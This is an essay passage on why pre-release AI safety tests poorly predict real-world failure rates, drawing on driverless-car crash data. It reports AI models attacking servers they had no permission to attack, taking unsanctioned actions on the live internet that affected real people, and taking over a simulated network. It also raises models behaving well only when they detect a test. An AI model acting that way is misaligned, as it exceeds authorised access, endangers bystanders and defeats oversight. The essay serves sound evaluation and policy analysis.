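None of these figures measures how often the released Astra attacks other people's software. Most customers don't give it nearly impossible security puzzles, and the released product has its classifiers and a monitoring system switched on. To estimate that rate, AISI would have to test the released product on tasks like those real customers give it. The figures do show that Astra's training doesn't reliably prevent such attacks, so customers and bystanders depend on the safeguards to stop the attacks.

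Which of the two models looks safer also depends on the test. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, each model worked on very hard security problems near a planted server that it had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the server in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. In AISI's test, Sol did far better than Astra. A regulator who had read only one of these results would have been confident about which model was safer, and might have been wrong.

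One explanation for AISI's result is that Astra attacked because it believed, correctly, that nothing was real. That would be reassuring only if models were good at telling simulated targets from real ones. AISI had run security tests with internet access in July 2026, and Willison quotes its finding of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts, including some aimed at real people. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that these actions came in 10 of the runs, mostly from Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI was unsure how far the model understood that the people were real. OpenAI says that Sol was responsible for two of the actions, and that AISI had disabled Sol's classifiers and had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet. The tests still used unreleased configurations, but the targets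 were outside the simulation.

Test conditions can also make a task easier or harder than it would be in real life. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated company network in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had no security staff to respond, one Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A larger budget or a human helper might have improved the models' results, though. OpenAI replied, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, that AISI tested a pre-release version and that the released one has stricter safeguards. The reply included no estimate of how often those safeguards would have stopped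 the attack.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Even if tests matched real use perfectly, they would be much smaller. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use answer billions a day. They tried to predict failures that hadn't yet happened from how close each test prompt came to causing one. Their method works like this:

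1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer. The researchers could often read this from the probabilities the model assigns to words, and otherwise asked the same question many times.
2. Convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten prompts with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such prompts are.
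4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. As powers of ten, these are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The method assumes that it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have an exponent of −2.25, which is a chance of about 1 in 180, and the worst in 100,000 would have a chance of about 1 in 50.

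Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across all the settings they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72 per cent of the time.

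The average error across settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so even a large ratio could be a small absolute difference, but the ratio would matter to anyone setting a limit on the risk of a rare catastrophe.

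The longest forecasts covered an increase of about a thousandfold, far short of the step from 1,000 test prompts to billions of real ones. Jones and colleagues also assumed that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt to the model. A follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), combines a method for estimating the risk of individual prompts with a similar kind of extrapolation. If a share s of prompts exceeds some level of risk, the chance of meeting at least one in n is

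1 − (1 − s)^n.

When s is 1 in 100,000, for example, that chance reaches 63 per cent after 100,000 prompts. This formula also requires prompts to be drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so it can help account for the size of a test but not for a change in what users ask.

### Counting crashes on real roads

Driverless cars offer the best case that a measured failure rate can be relied on in use, because companies have measured the rate in use. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far such cars would have to drive to show they were safe before going into use. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do better would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years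 to cover that distance. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. The reasoning is the same as in the billion-hour argument about aircraft, but the required mileage is low enough for a large fleet to reach.

Waymo started carrying passengers in a few areas and kept counting crashes as it expanded. It reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It says they were involved in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. That implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. Waymo also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It counts every crash its cars are involved in, whoever was at fault.

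Waymo's figures for serious crashes are based on small numbers. For the miles up to March 2026, Waymo reported 94 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 47. That implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. Even if the 50 is exactly right, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 82 to 99 per cent because of chance alone, though 82 per cent would still be a large improvement.

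Recipients can check some of this without relying on Waymo's word. Since 2021 the American road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and Waymo times its updates to match. A crash is also much harder to hide than a failed test because it tends to leave evidence that the company doesn't control, such as a police report, a damaged car or an injured person's legal claim.

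Insurance claims provide another check. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims against Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles with a human baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims. Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injury. Human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. People who want compensation have a reason to file claims, and claims partly reflect fault, which the crash counts leave out. Waymo took part in the study, but Swiss Re's business depends on estimating such risks correctly.

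### What critics dispute

Much of the criticism concerns the human baseline. People often don't tell the police about minor crashes, while Waymo has to report them, so a direct comparison would be unfair to Waymo, but a correction that assumes too many unreported human crashes would favour it. Waymo (2023) said that the human data needed careful calibration, and that comparisons between driverless systems should allow for road types, traffic, weather and hours of operation. Even if the benchmark overstated human injury crashes by half, though, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73 per cent.

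Critics can also object that the human baseline includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern brakes. Beating that baseline shows that replacing average drivers would prevent injuries, but it doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, careful person in a new car. Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Their record is therefore little evidence of how safe they would be on country lanes or in snow.

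The evidence on deaths is still the weakest part of the case. Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. If such a death counts, as it does under Waymo's own method, the requirement rises to at least 435 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over 270 million miles, which is too few to show a large difference yet. Waymo hasn't proved that it reduces deaths, as critics say, but the fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect that it does.

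An average can also hide a particular weakness. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Cars rarely encounter stopped school buses, and no child had been hurt, so the problem hardly affected the injury figures. The school district found the violations by reviewing video from its buses.

### Why updates reopen the question

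Crash rates from real roads are better evidence of how often a system fails in use than tests before release, because they come from real use. The inputs are real, the safeguards are the ones the company installed, and there is no separate test for the car to detect. But the rates apply to the software versions that drove the recorded miles, in the places where they drove them. Waymo's 270 million miles combine many versions, and an update could make the next version worse at something the earlier ones did well.

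New evidence accumulates faster when the fleet is larger and the type of failure is more common. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. Human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes over that distance. A new version that was no safer than human drivers would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of having three or fewer, so Waymo could detect such a decline within three months. Human drivers would be involved in only about 0.5 deaths on average over the same distance, so comparing deaths could not show whether one update had made them more likely.

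A company can reduce the danger by releasing a new version to a small part of its fleet first. It can also use earlier miles as evidence about the new version if it can show which parts the update did not change. Neither is possible when the whole fleet changes at once and nobody outside the company knows what changed.

### What would settle the matter for general-purpose models

The closest equivalent for a language model would be a random sample of real requests, graded by people or programs that the developer doesn't control. If an independent tester drew 3,000 requests at random from a month's use and found no harmful answers, the bound of 1 in 1,000 would apply to that month's use, provided the grading was accurate. Retesting with fresh prompts can't establish this, because somebody still has to guess what users will ask. The tester would need access to private conversations, which the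 developer could provide on its own premises with names removed.

Each answer in the sample should come with a record of the exact version, instructions, tools and safeguards that produced it. The sample should also include extra requests of the unusual kinds, weighted so that they don't distort the overall failure rate. After an update, the developer could send 1 per cent of its traffic to the new version and keep the rest on the old one. For a service with a million requests a day, that would give the tester 10,000 requests a day from which to draw the next sample.

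Some failures won't be visible in the conversation. Someone would have to follow patients afterwards to learn whether medical advice was wrong, as Wong's team did with sepsis. The tester would also need another company's records to learn whether an agent had broken into that company's computers. A requirement to report serious incidents, like NHTSA's for crashes, would help with failures that a victim notices.

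Developers could also show how well their tests predict use. OpenAI's simulation implies that its monitor would flag a serious action by Astra in about 0.063 per cent of its employees' coding tasks. OpenAI already monitors that work, so it could publish the observed rate beside the forecast. One match would prove little, but if a developer published 59 such forecasts in advance and all 59 fell within a factor of two of the observed rate, a regulator could say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of the developer's forecasts are that accurate. This assumes that the forecasts are independent and that the next model resembles the earlier ones. The comparison would also show whether awareness of being tested matters, since a model that behaved well only when it detected a test would do worse in use than forecast.

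Even a good record in use would be weaker evidence about deliberate attacks than about ordinary use. Ordinary users won't all change their questions because a model passed a review, but attackers look for methods that still work and share the ones they find. A newly published method could make last month's failure rate useless overnight. A regulator would need to know how quickly the developer can detect and block a new attack, and how much harm the model could do before then.
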